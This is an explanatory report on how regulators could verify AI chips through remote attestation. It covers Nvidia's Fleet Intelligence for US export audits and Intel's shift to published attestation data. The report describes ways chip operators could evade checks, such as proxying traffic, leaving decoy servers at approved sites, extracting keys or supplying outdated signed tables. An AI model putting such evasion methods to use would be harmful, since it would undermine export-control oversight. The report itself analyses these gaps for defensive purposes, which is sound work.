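# Regulator-run verification of AI chips using only the chipmaker's published certificates and reference values

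## What is checked, and who can do the checking

In regulator-run verification of AI chips, a public authority (the regulator) uses its own software to check the signed reports that the chips produce about themselves. The chipmaker only publishes the data that the check requires. The regulator might be an export-control office, such as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the US Commerce Department, or a body that several states set up under a treaty on AI development. In either case, it wants to know the state of chips it does not hold.

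Regulators would verify chips through remote attestation, a procedure in which a device signs a report of its identity and state so that a distant party can check it. Companies can use it to decide which laptops may join their networks, and cloud customers can use it to check a rented machine before sending it confidential data. A regulator's task is harder because the company that owns the chip may have a reason to cheat and keeps the chip in its own building.

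### How a chip reports on itself

During manufacture, the chipmaker places a private key in the chip. This key is a secret number, mathematically linked to a public key that anyone may have. The chip uses the private key to sign a message by computing from it a second number, the signature, that nobody without the key could have computed. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. Nvidia fuses the private key into the hardware of its recent data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, which do much of the world's AI work), as its white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* explains (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

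No one can tell from a public key alone whose chip it belongs to, so the chipmaker issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key sits in a genuine chip. Another certificate authenticates the key that signed the first, and so on up to the root certificate, which the chipmaker signs for itself. The verifier, the software that checks the report, has to accept the root certificate from the start. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's GPUs, traces a chain of five certificates. According to the paper, at start-up the GPU uses its fused secret and measurements of its firmware to derive a separate key, which signs the reports. It then certifies this key with the fused key. A change in the measured firmware would thus give the chip a different signing key.

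Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. A measurement is the chip's record of a piece of firmware or of a setting. It is usually a hash, a short number computed from a file by a standard formula. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. An Nvidia report has room for 64 measurements.

A genuine report from last year would still carry a valid signature. To prevent its reuse, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, which the chip must include in what it signs. For a nonce n, measurements m and a private key k, the chip returns m and s = Sign(k, n, m). The verifier uses the public key to check s against m and the n it just sent, and accepts the signature only if they match.

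The nonce shows when the signature was made, but not when the measurements were taken. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334, January 2023), from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, notes that a device may collect values at start-up and sign them much later. This delay should make little difference to Nvidia's firmware records, because the hardware blocks any change to loaded firmware until the next reset, according to the chipmaker's own account, given by Nertney and Mandakolathur.

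### Six roles, and who may fill them

RFC 9334 defines the roles in any attestation scheme by what each takes in and puts out, without prescribing a protocol. The attester is the device, here the chip, and it produces evidence, a signed report that no one has yet appraised. The verifier appraises the evidence and issues an attestation result, a verdict that it signs in its own name. The relying party acts on the result, for instance by granting or refusing access.

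The verifier needs three inputs besides the evidence. An endorser vouches for the device, chiefly through the certificate that ties the device's key to a genuine chip. A reference value provider states which measurements approved firmware should produce. The verifier owner sets the appraisal policy, the rules for which device states pass.

In the IETF's definitions, a manufacturer is typically the endorser and the reference value provider, and an administrator is typically the verifier owner. The definition of the verifier doesn't mention who typically fills that role. One organisation may fill several of the roles or only one, and Nvidia's GPUs already support both arrangements. Nvidia is endorser, reference value provider and verifier when its cloud service, the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), compares a GPU's evidence with known-good values. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*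 describes the same family of GPUs reporting to a verifier that runs inside the customer's own virtual machine and fetches its reference values from Nvidia, an arrangement that requires no change to the chip.

The verifier's owner has the final say on what passes. *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) is a draft that the IETF's steering group has approved as an update to RFC 9334. (Fossati works at Nvidia.) Under the draft, the device, the endorser and the reference value provider may all supply hints about how to compare values, but the verifier owner is "authoritative" for the policy on evidence. That policy also sets who may vouch for what, because if the evidence could decide this, the device would be choosing who judges it. For example, a verifier might accept an operating-system vendor's claims about the operating system but not about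 the hardware.

The one narrow exception is that an endorser may attach a condition to its statement. For example, it may say that a security certification applies only to chips in a certain range of serial numbers with the firmware set up in a certain way. The endorser decides when that condition holds, but the verifier's owner still decides whether to take the certification into account.

### Endorsements are not reference values

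The phrase "public endorsements" is often used loosely for everything a chipmaker publishes to make checking possible, but this covers two kinds of data with different purposes. In Thaler and colleagues' terms, an endorsement is a statement about a device's actual state, made by someone other than the device. Firmware starts in layers, and each layer can measure the one above it, but there is no layer below the bottom one to measure it, so an endorsement typically vouches for the bottom layer.

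A reference value describes an acceptable or unacceptable state for the verifier to compare with what it finds on the chip. At any moment, a chip has one value for each measured item, but the reference may be a set of values. The policy can require the chip's value to be on a list of allowed values, absent from a list of forbidden ones, or between a minimum and a maximum. Chipmakers distribute reference values in signed files called reference integrity manifests (RIMs), each of which covers one version of the firmware or driver.

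A false endorsement lets a counterfeit pass as a genuine chip, while a false reference value can let a genuine chip pass with firmware it should not be running, or make a sound chip fail. Nvidia described a failure of this last kind in an advisory on its Hopper GPUs. To avoid unnecessary returns, the company had permanently switched off faulty memory channels on some of them, which changed the measurements that attestation covers. Those chips could fail the check although nobody had tampered with them. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, and the verifier owner can set a policy of accepting the known repair or requiring an explanation for each chip.

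Certificates and reference values also go out of date. A chipmaker may discover that a key has leaked or that firmware it approved has a vulnerability, so it must publish revocation data as well. This is signed notice that a certificate should no longer be trusted, provided as a list or in answer to an online query. Expiry dates can't replace it. Thaler and colleagues describe how someone who only relays endorsements could pass on an old, unexpired one and withhold the newer one that cancels it. They conclude that the verifier needs either a trusted source for the current set or a separate way to learn about cancellations.

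The chipmaker's published data consists of certificates, reference values and revocation data. Some of it is already open to anyone. For example, Nvidia distributes the certificates used in attestation through a public web address, Nvidia Device Identity Services.

### Two arrangements

A regulator can have the chipmaker run the verifier on the chips and report a verdict, or it can run its own verifier using the chipmaker's published data.

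| Role | If the chipmaker checks | If the regulator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The chip | The chip |
| Endorser | Chipmaker | Chipmaker |
| Reference value provider | Chipmaker | Chipmaker |
| Verifier | Chipmaker | Regulator |
| Verifier owner, who sets the policy on evidence | Chipmaker | Regulator |
| Relying party | Regulator | Regulator |

The United States currently relies on the chipmaker. Nvidia's own tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to a company release quoted by Business Standard in *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

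There are reasonable arguments for letting the chipmaker do the checking. Verdicts can take a common form even though evidence varies by vendor and device. The IETF adds that a relying party that accepts signed verdicts needs a trust relationship only with the verifier and can keep its own policy simple. That might well appeal to an authority with few engineers. Privacy is also an argument for limiting who sees the evidence, since a report that reveals weak firmware is useful to an attacker.

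A regulator that relies on the chipmaker's verifier gives up control over the judgement. It can still set rules for how it treats a verdict, but it cannot make the verifier fail a firmware version that the chipmaker is willing to pass. It also cannot detect a wrong verdict from the verdict alone, and holding the evidence does not by itself solve this. In what the IETF calls the background-check model, the device sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to the verifier and waits for a verdict. A regulator in that position would hold every report without having checked any of them. If the chipmaker's service is unavailable, the regulator gets no verdict at all.

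A regulator that runs the verifier sets the policy and does the calculations itself, but it still relies on the chipmaker. Its software has to store the chipmaker's root certificate as its starting point, so the regulator accepts the chipmaker's word about which keys belong to genuine chips.

### What a report can and cannot show

If the evidence passes, a regulator learns which chip signed the report, which firmware the chip had loaded and what settings were in force. This works only on chips with the right hardware. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's mechanism requires data-centre parts and does not cover a consumer Blackwell card.

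The certificate identifies a chip but not its owner. The IETF gives the example of a company that wants to admit only the laptops it owns to its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. The maker's endorsement does not distinguish between the two. An export authority would likewise need its own list of which chips it had licensed to whom. It could load the keys of those individual chips into its verifier, an option the IETF also describes, so that the software would accept only them. Even then, a chip transferred without notice would still produce valid reports.

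The chipmaker's certificates and reference values also don't show where a chip is located. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from an industry body that writes specifications for secure hardware, notes that a cloud operator's verifier may consider whether a machine is installed in the expected data centre. But the operator knows where it installed its machines because it controls the supply chain, and a foreign regulator lacks that control.

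Timed replies can narrow down where a chip is. If a server at a known place sends a challenge and receives the chip's reply after t seconds, the chip lies within ct/2 of the server, where c is the speed of light, because no signal travels faster than light. For a reply after ten milliseconds, that distance is about 1,500 kilometres. Several servers together confine the chip to a smaller area, provided that the replies come from the chip in question.

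That proviso is serious because a signature shows only that somebody used the chip's key. An owner who extracted the key could leave a decoy to answer the challenges and ship the real chip elsewhere. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats that Nvidia's design does not address, and Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, name focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as possible tools for extracting the key.

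Tee and Happel propose recognising a chip instead by the small irregularities that manufacturing leaves in it. Their test program makes the processors within a GPU race one another to a shared counter and records the order of arrival, which differs from chip to chip and so serves as a fingerprint. In a small trial on 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs always did. They have not yet shown that the fingerprint survives transport or changes in temperature, or that nobody could simulate a chip fast enough to pass the timed test. Someone would also have to record each chip's fingerprint before sale.

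The attestation report also does not cover the computation the chip performs. Nvidia's measurements describe firmware and configuration, and the customer's programs start only after attestation has succeeded. Nvidia says the exchange typically happens once, at start-up. It built attestation as part of confidential computing, a mode that shields the customer's code and data from whoever operates the machine, which does not help an inspector.

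Showing what a chip has computed would require more than the chipmaker's certificates and reference values. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe workload certificates, in which a chip would sign a statement that, for example, particular code and data produced a particular model. A limited version exists, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists workload attestation to a regulator among the capabilities that need research and development before AI accelerators can provide them at the standard governance would need.

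These checks cover only chips that respond. A chip that does not respond may be broken, unplugged or in another country, and the regulator cannot tell which from the other chips' reports. Under the IETF's default, the relying party does not consider a device compliant until it receives an authentic result. A regulator could adopt that rule if it knew which chips should be reporting and had something to withhold from the owners of those that did not. The Trusted Computing Group observes that verdicts have no effect on security if they go into a log nobody reads, and the same is true of checks that carry no such consequence.

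## Nvidia checks and the US export authority audits

In the US arrangement as of December 2026, Nvidia checks its own chips and BIS, the US export authority, audits the companies that hold them. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for monitoring GPUs. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the tool's records feed BIS audits. The announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before Congress, where lawmakers wanted answers about reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China.

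Press accounts differ on whether Nvidia or the neoclouds would provide verification to the government. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia would verify the hardware's identity and location during BIS inspections. According to the Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*, a Bloomberg story, the neoclouds would supply location information for government audits. Nvidia's release, as quoted by Business Standard, supports the second version because it describes customers verifying their products for BIS. The neocloud therefore has to satisfy the auditor, but TechRadar's version is also partly right, since the result the neocloud presents comes from Nvidia's servers.

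### From the chip to the auditor

A neocloud first installs a small program, the agent, on each server that holds GPUs. The neocloud gets an enrolment token from Nvidia's website, and the agent exchanges it for login credentials and the addresses of Nvidia's servers, according to *Usage*, a page of Nvidia's documentation for the tool. The agent then streams readings such as temperature, power use and hardware errors to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects, and says that the agent does not change the server's configuration.

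For the integrity check, the agent requests evidence from the GPU, which signs its measurements. One of the addresses that the agent stores at enrolment is for nonces, so Nvidia, not BIS, appears to supply them. The agent sends the evidence to NRAS, which compares it with the reference integrity manifests that Nvidia generates when it builds each version of the GPU's start-up firmware. NRAS returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia says that the checks run daily or on demand and that customers see the results on a dashboard.

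This step discards much of the information, reducing GPU evidence that can contain dozens of measurements to a one-word verdict. The tool also has data fields for the reason behind the verdict, any extra information and the time of the last check, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes.

The customer can download an inventory of its machines as a table, which includes each machine's name, network address, GPU type and count, location and integrity check result. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* adds when each machine joined the service and, if applicable, when it was removed.

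Nvidia will also sign this table. Nvidia's *Reports* recommends the signed version for "regulatory compliance, audits, and supply-chain verification workflows". The recipient downloads Nvidia's public key and checks the signature with cosign, a free program. A valid signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the table and that nobody has altered it since. A neocloud therefore can't change a fail to a pass or delete an unfavorable row before handing over the file.

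The signed table is probably the record that BIS would audit, although press accounts of the announcement don't specify a format. In its instructions, Nvidia assumes that the customer passes the file on. If the signature does not verify, Nvidia advises the recipient to ask the customer for a new copy before concluding that the report is forged.

### Which chips the tool covers

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. For comparison, Nvidia describes its own cloud fleet as hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The 100,000 figure counts the GPUs that the tool monitors, and the tool may not be able to attest all of them.

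Fleet Intelligence can monitor five generations of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs: Ampere, Ada Lovelace, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Its attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hopper chips also support attestation, but Fleet Intelligence does not offer it for them. For now, a neocloud that runs Hopper chips can show BIS an inventory of them, but no cryptographic check backs it.

Bugs in the software that compiles the inventory can make it inaccurate. In one version of the tool, Nvidia fixed a fault that had given GB200 GPUs, a Blackwell product, duplicate serial numbers in the machine details. In another, it fixed a fault that had stopped the agent from sending any machine details when the driver software couldn't detect one of a server's GPUs. The agent now reports the GPUs it can detect. An operator looking for overheating chips could tolerate these ordinary bugs, but they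 matter more to an auditor who is trying to establish whether all 8,000 licensed chips are still present.

### How the tool establishes location

A GPU's evidence covers its firmware and configuration, so Nvidia has to determine the GPU's location another way. While Nvidia was still developing its location software, Reuters reported that the software would time messages between customers' systems and Nvidia's servers. The estimate would be roughly as precise as ordinary internet geolocation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, which relayed the report. The Decoder took the same report to mean that the software could indicate the country. At that stage, Nvidia had not formally confirmed that the software could locate hardware.

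Nvidia has since said that the tool verifies location, but has not said how. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted after the announcement that Nvidia had not given a start date for the requirement or the exact method of verifying location for audits.

The documentation shows several kinds of data that could feed into the answer, and they are not equally hard to fake:

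| Data | Where it comes from | How an operator could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compute zone, a label for a group of machines | The operator types it in when enrolling the agent | Type in another label |
| Public network address | The server's internet connection | Send the traffic through a proxy elsewhere |
| Reply times, if Nvidia uses them | Messages between the customer's system and Nvidia | Answer from a different machine near the approved site |

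Reply times are the most useful of these, since no operator can make a reply arrive early, but they locate only the machine that answers. If the agent's software answers, the operator could leave a server at the approved site and move the GPUs abroad. The server would answer the timed messages and forward the daily request for evidence to the distant chips, which would sign it. The command-line tool in Nvidia's *Introduction* to its attestation software already accepts evidence from a file in place of a GPU in the same machine. Nvidia could close this gap by timing the chip's own signed reply, and it may already do so, but it has not published enough for an outsider to tell.

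Nvidia also checks chips in person, and here too the inspectors work for the chipmaker. It says it will continue "post-shipment verifications at customer sites" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A visit can catch a decoy server that a timing test would miss, but it shows only where the chips were that day.

### What the law requires

Nvidia sets the requirement to run Fleet Intelligence as a supplier's term for its customers. TechRadar notes that the company has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties will be.

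On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. It took effect on 19 November. According to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, the rule is meant to stop foreign users from getting around export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Martin reports that BIS said the five countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Nvidia says it is applying the remote-access rules worldwide.

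Nvidia has asked Congress to give the rules an explicit basis in law. The House passed a bill on the subject, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

The new rule gives companies a reason to accept monitoring, because BIS can now refuse them a licence. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the Nvidia reseller International Computer Concepts, which has a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval. He also worried that the rule would slow business with customers who had already passed proper screening.

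Fleet Intelligence can help BIS with only part of what the rule covers. A Chinese company that rents GPUs in Malaysia never moves a chip, and every GPU it uses can pass attestation in the approved building. Nvidia has separately told neoclouds to limit Chinese clients to 49%, according to Tom's Hardware. BIS or Nvidia would need the neocloud's customer records to check that limit, because the chips' evidence does not identify the tenant.

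Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require a location-verification mechanism on advanced chips before export. Licence holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to another user or had been the target of tampering.

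Under that text, the Commerce Department may verify the ownership and location of exported chips in any way it finds appropriate. It may also keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, and require licence holders to supply the information. The department doesn't have to use these powers, and it could run a verifier itself or accept Nvidia's results. The record would be a clearer change from today's arrangement, in which Nvidia's servers hold the running inventory and customers download extracts from it.

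### The case for letting Nvidia check

The best argument for the arrangement is that it already works on many chips. Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026. The service needs no new hardware and is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. Its agent should use less than 500 megabytes of memory and under 1% of a server's processor time, which is negligible on a machine built for AI. BIS can receive its first report without writing software or running servers.

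Operators also benefit, because the software agent that collects evidence alerts them to failing memory, overheating and idle GPUs. The chief scientific officer of Lambda, a cloud company that tried the tool early, praised its alerts for catching both active failures and early warning signs. A government software agent that only checked for smuggling would be much harder to get onto a foreign company's servers, and operators would have little reason to keep it running properly.

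Nvidia also has the advantage of knowing its own products. It creates the reference values as it builds the firmware, so NRAS can have them before anyone outside the company. It knows about harmless changes, such as the memory channels it switched off on some Hopper chips. It is also likely to hear of many security flaws before the public does, and Fleet Intelligence already compares customers' machines with Nvidia's database of known vulnerabilities. In the weeks before a flaw it knows about becomes public, Nvidia could in principle treat affected chips as suspect while a regulator's verifier still passed them.

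These are strong reasons to get Nvidia's information, but weaker reasons to let Nvidia decide which chips pass. A chipmaker can supply reference values, known repairs and warnings without making that decision, and Nvidia's attestation tool can already check evidence locally, without NRAS. Nvidia's early knowledge of flaws is a reason to let it decide only if it would act on that knowledge against paying customers, and it earns its money by selling the chips being checked.

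For a regulator starting from nothing, this is still clearly better than having the neocloud declare on paper what it has, because the arrangement makes cheating harder. The remaining weakness is that BIS is limited in what it can find out about Nvidia's part of the work.

### What BIS cannot check from a report

Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia gives BIS a signed table of 1,000 servers, all marked as passing. BIS can confirm that the table came from Nvidia, but it cannot recalculate any of the results, because the download contains only the table and its signature, not the GPUs' evidence. If a software error or someone at Nvidia had caused NRAS to pass a chip that should have failed, BIS would receive the same table.

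The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wouldn't know Nvidia's criteria for passing a chip, beyond the requirement that it have an up-to-date "known-good configuration", as Nvidia calls it. If BIS objected to a firmware version that Nvidia still accepts, it could look for that version in the inventory's firmware column. But the agent supplies those details from a server that the operator controls. Only the chip's signed measurements would show which firmware it had loaded, and those go to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS).

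BIS has the same difficulty confirming which chips were checked. Each row in the table describes a machine, and BIS has to take Nvidia's word that the GPUs in that machine are the ones that signed the evidence. If BIS had the evidence, it could check the chips' keys against its own list of licensed chips.

The table may also leave out chips. Customers can limit a report to certain dates, zones, groups of machines or tags, and a valid signature shows that the table is unaltered, not that it covers the whole fleet. An operator can also stop the agent or withdraw a server from the service with a single command. That leaves a trace, since removed machines stay in the inventory reports with the time of their removal. But if a server never joined, BIS could find it only by comparing the table with export licences, sales records or a count on site. BIS would need to make the same comparison even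 if it ran the verifier itself.

A report is also a poor basis for reopening a case. In 2028, researchers might discover that owners had been able to fake the measurements of one approved firmware version. If BIS had kept the evidence, it could search two years of records for chips recorded as running that version and send inspectors to those sites. With only the tables, it would have a list of passes and the version numbers that the agents had supplied.

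Asking for a new copy of a report would not help. Nvidia designed the service to reproduce past reports byte for byte, so that customers can get a fresh signature when the company changes its signing key. The new copy would have a valid signature but contain the old verdicts.

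## Intel's move from a checking service to published data

For years, Intel checked its processors' evidence on its own servers, much as Nvidia does now. It closed that service on 2 April 2025, and anyone can now check a recent Intel server processor using data that Intel publishes. Although these processors are CPUs rather than AI chips, Intel's change is the clearest completed case of a chipmaker handing verification over to others.

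The evidence concerns two features of Intel's processors, Software Guard Extensions (SGX) and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). SGX lets a program run in an enclave, an area of memory that the processor shields from the rest of the machine. TDX gives similar protection to a whole virtual machine.

### The service that Intel closed

Under the old arrangement, a company that wanted to check an enclave sent the evidence to Intel's web service, which verified it. The company needed a commercial licence to use the service for a finished product.

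The service relied on a signature scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), which Intel intended for privacy on PCs and workstations. Each processor had its own signing key, but the key belonged to a group. Intel could verify that a member of a valid group had signed the evidence without learning which one. In one mode, nobody could tell whether two signatures came from the same processor. EPID would be a poor fit for an export authority, which needs to know which of its licensed chips signed the evidence.

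In 2018, Intel released Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), a set of software components that others could use to build their own verifiers. Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) gives the reason as consistent feedback that large enterprises and service providers wanted to do their own attestation. Intel's guide to DCAP lists four kinds of customer that the old service did not suit:

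- those whose networks can't reach internet services
- those reluctant to outsource trust decisions
- those with widely distributed applications that benefit from having no single point of verification
- those whose requirements conflict with EPID's privacy properties.

A regulator would share at least the second and fourth concerns.

Intel then dropped EPID from its newer large server processors. It said data-centre customers had moved to the newer method because it gave them more control and meant "relying less on Intel infrastructure". The old service could not check the new processors. When a user asked whether he could keep using it for one of them, Intel's support staff replied that the service provider had to build its own attestation service.

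Intel's *End of Life Announcement* gives more practical reasons for the closure itself. Many products that used the old service had reached or were nearing the end of support, newer products worked only with DCAP, and Intel wanted to focus on the newer ones. Intel later confirmed that it had shut down every version of the service on the planned date.

Intel therefore built the replacement to meet customer demand, and the age of the hardware determined when it closed the original. Intel does not mention public oversight as a reason. The two methods overlapped for more than six years. DCAP requires newer hardware with a feature called Flexible Launch Control, so older processors without it presumably lost remote attestation when the service closed.

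### What Intel publishes instead

Intel still runs servers for attestation, but under DCAP these servers supply data to verifiers that others run. Its Provisioning Certification Service provides device certificates, revocation lists and tables of firmware levels through interfaces that Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* describes as publicly accessible. Intel also publishes the source code of a library that performs the checks.

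The certificates are the endorsements, and each one also records a machine's security version numbers. Intel can raise a component's number when an update fixes a security flaw, so a higher number means the component has more of the fixes. The tables of reference values list the version numbers Intel expects for each processor type and give a status for each combination.

Intel still has a role before a server produces any evidence. The operator of a server with several processors has to send Intel a file describing the machine, and Intel confirms that the processors are genuine and have not been revoked before it issues a certificate. A regulator could check the evidence without asking Intel for a verdict, but only if Intel had certified the machine.

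### One appraisal by hand

The verifier first checks that the signatures chain back to Intel's root certificate and that Intel has not revoked any certificate in that chain. It also checks the quoting enclave, the Intel program that signs the evidence on the machine, against an identity that Intel publishes. It can then look up the machine's firmware level.

The machine's certificate contains 17 numbers for this purpose. Sixteen describe components such as microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. The last is the version of the provisioning certification enclave (PCE), an Intel program that helps certify the machine's signing key. Intel's documentation includes a sample table, issued on 13 April 2022, with two levels:

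| Level | Components 1 to 8 | Components 9 to 16 | PCE | Level date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 2 | All 0 | 11 | 10 November 2021 | Up to date |
| Second | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 2 | All 0 | 5 | 4 January 2018 | Out of date |

The machine has 16 component numbers and a PCE number, and each level in the table lists a minimum for each of them. The machine meets a level if every number is at least the minimum. The verifier checks the levels from the top of the table down and takes the status of the first one the machine meets.

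Suppose machine A has the component numbers in the table and a PCE number of 11. It meets the first level, so it is up to date. Machine B has the same component numbers but a PCE number of 8. It fails the first level because 8 is less than 11 but meets the second because 8 is more than 5, so it is out of date.

Machine C has a PCE number of 11 and a first component of 3, which is better than the table requires. But its fourth component is 1, and both levels require at least 2. A high number for one component cannot make up for a low number for another, so machine C meets neither level and is unsupported under Intel's rules.

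Real cases look much the same. In a support thread about failing SGX programs, Intel staff pointed out that a machine's first component was at version 4 when the latest was 7.

The sample shows only two of the seven statuses. "Configuration needed" means the machine has the latest updates but may need a change of settings. Another status means the software inside the enclave may need extra protection, and two more combine these problems with each other or with missing updates. "Revoked" means Intel considers the platform untrustworthy. If Intel changed the second level's status to revoked, machine B would become revoked even though nothing on it had changed.

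For TDX, the verifier compares up to 16 more numbers from the signed report in the same way. A regulator could do the comparison in a spreadsheet. Because the numbers are ordered, they are also easier to check than the hashes in Nvidia's manifests, which can only match or differ.

### Who decides whether the machine passes

Intel supplies the status, but the verifier's owner decides what to do about it. Intel's documentation gives the example of a machine that is out of date only because it lacks fixes for very minor flaws. The relying party may treat that machine as up to date if it accepts the risk.

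Intel's *Platform TCB* contains sample policies for this decision. ("TCB" stands for trusted computing base, all the hardware, firmware and software that the protection depends on.) One sets a minimum date for the machine's level. Another accepts an out-of-date machine for seven months after its level's date, to give operators time to install updates. Policies of this kind give different results for machines A and B on the day that Intel issued the sample table:

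| Policy | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only machines that are up to date | Pass | Fail |
| Also accept an out-of-date machine for seven months after its level's date | Pass | Fail, because the seven months ended in August 2018 |
| Accept any level dated 1 January 2018 or later | Pass | Pass |

A regulator would need to read such samples carefully before borrowing them. The seven-month policy counts "configuration needed" as up to date, which may be too lenient if the regulator is worried about settings that the chip's owner controls. The check is also looser than it appears from a comment in the code. According to the comment, a machine must have an acceptable status and be within the seven months, but the code passes a machine that meets either condition, which matches Intel's description of the policy.

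The policy can also depend on particular flaws. Intel's tables can list the security advisories behind a status, and the verifier's owner can allow some and forbid others. An export authority might use this to tolerate a flaw that crashes the machine but not one that lets the machine's owner forge evidence.

That approach needs a complete list of advisories, and Intel's library has not always provided one. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* says that the library could omit advisories about the TDX software in two rounds of updates, from 2024 and 2025. The status and date were still correct, but until Intel fixed the fault in late 2025, a machine affected by an omitted advisory could have passed a policy that forbade that advisory. In August, Intel (2026) issued a security advisory about the same library returning too little detail, and this may be the same fault.

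Once a processor reaches the end of its support period, Intel stops assessing it for new flaws, and the newest tables no longer give it any positive status. A bank can buy a new server, but an export authority may still need to keep track of the old chip. The authority would then have to decide what counts as acceptable for hardware that its maker no longer examines.

### Old tables with valid signatures

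When Intel releases security fixes, it publishes a new table that requires them. It keeps the old table available for a while because operators need time to update their machines. A verifier can request the "early" table, usually available on the day Intel discloses the flaws, or the "standard" table, which usually starts requiring the fixes 12 months later. The standard table is the default.

Both tables have valid signatures. If the operator supplies the table along with the evidence, it could choose the standard one and make a machine that lacks a year of fixes appear up to date.

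In *Act now*, Beekman (2025) describes how this became a serious problem. The valid versions used to be at most six weeks apart. Intel extended the gap to as much as six months for the March 2024 fixes, and then to 12 months for the November 2024 fixes. Beekman works for Fortanix, a security company that says it raised the problem with Intel in September 2024. Fortanix has a commercial interest in the story because it advertises its own verifier as already fixed, but Intel's documentation confirms the 12-month gap.

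Intel's remedy uses the TCB evaluation data number, a counter in each table that goes up with every round of security updates. A verifier can use this number to tell whether its table is old only if it also has the latest number. In April 2025, according to Beekman, Intel began to publish a signed list of recent numbers. A verifier can now check its table's number against the list and reject the table if it is older than the verifier's owner allows.

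Verifiers can also request a table by number. Scott_R_Intel explains in the Intel forum post *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* that this helps when a second round of updates arrives within the 12 months. The verifier can then ask for the table between the early and standard versions.

The dates for three recent rounds show how much the choice matters:

| Round of updates | Early table | Standard table |
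|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

Under this schedule, a regulator that doesn't specify a version will get the round 20 TDX tables until February 2027, even if it contacts Intel directly. It would miss every fix in round 21, with no sign that anything was wrong.

A regulator should also save every table it uses so that it can recheck its verdicts later, because Intel's servers refuse requests for tables older than the current standard one.

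### Mistakes, expiry dates and retired versions

The early table is sometimes worse than the standard one. After the May 2025 updates, Intel discovered that it had been "over-enforcing" its requirements. Scott_R_Intel explains in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that the early tables required new BIOS firmware on some machines when a microcode update loaded by the operating system should have been enough. Intel planned the first corrections for 8 August, nearly three months later. Until then, an operator checked against the early tables could install the fix Intel intended and still not get the best status, while verifiers using the standard tables avoided the error.

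If the regulator had treated that status as a licence violation, it would have accused an honest operator because of Intel's mistake. Running its own verifier would not have helped the regulator notice the mistake, because the software would have correctly applied the wrong table. A regulator would need to let operators challenge a result before it imposed a penalty.

Verifiers also had to deal with the expiry of the certificate for the key that signs Intel's tables. It was valid for seven years, until 21 May 2025. As that date approached, a developer named Kimura asked in the Intel forum thread *Intel SGX TCB Signing Certificate Expiry on May 21, 2025* whether a replacement was coming. An Intel moderator replied that the company had issued one that day, and Kimura confirmed that it worked. Kimura then asked which date counts if the certificate expires before a table signed with its key,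 but nobody replied in the thread.

After 21 May, a verifier that strictly enforces expiry dates would have rejected tables signed under the old certificate. If it had no replacement tables, every machine would have failed at once. The verifier's owner needs to monitor Intel's expiry dates and decide in advance whether a lapse by Intel should count against the operators.

Verifiers also need fresh copies of revocation lists. In 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail and built an automated program that used a genuine Intel key to produce fake evidence. Intel updated its revocation lists and told verifiers to refresh any copy from before the afternoon of 9 November. It warned that the checking tool supplied with the researchers' program used an old list and would still accept the fake evidence. A regulator that checked only a list stored before the update would also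 have accepted it.

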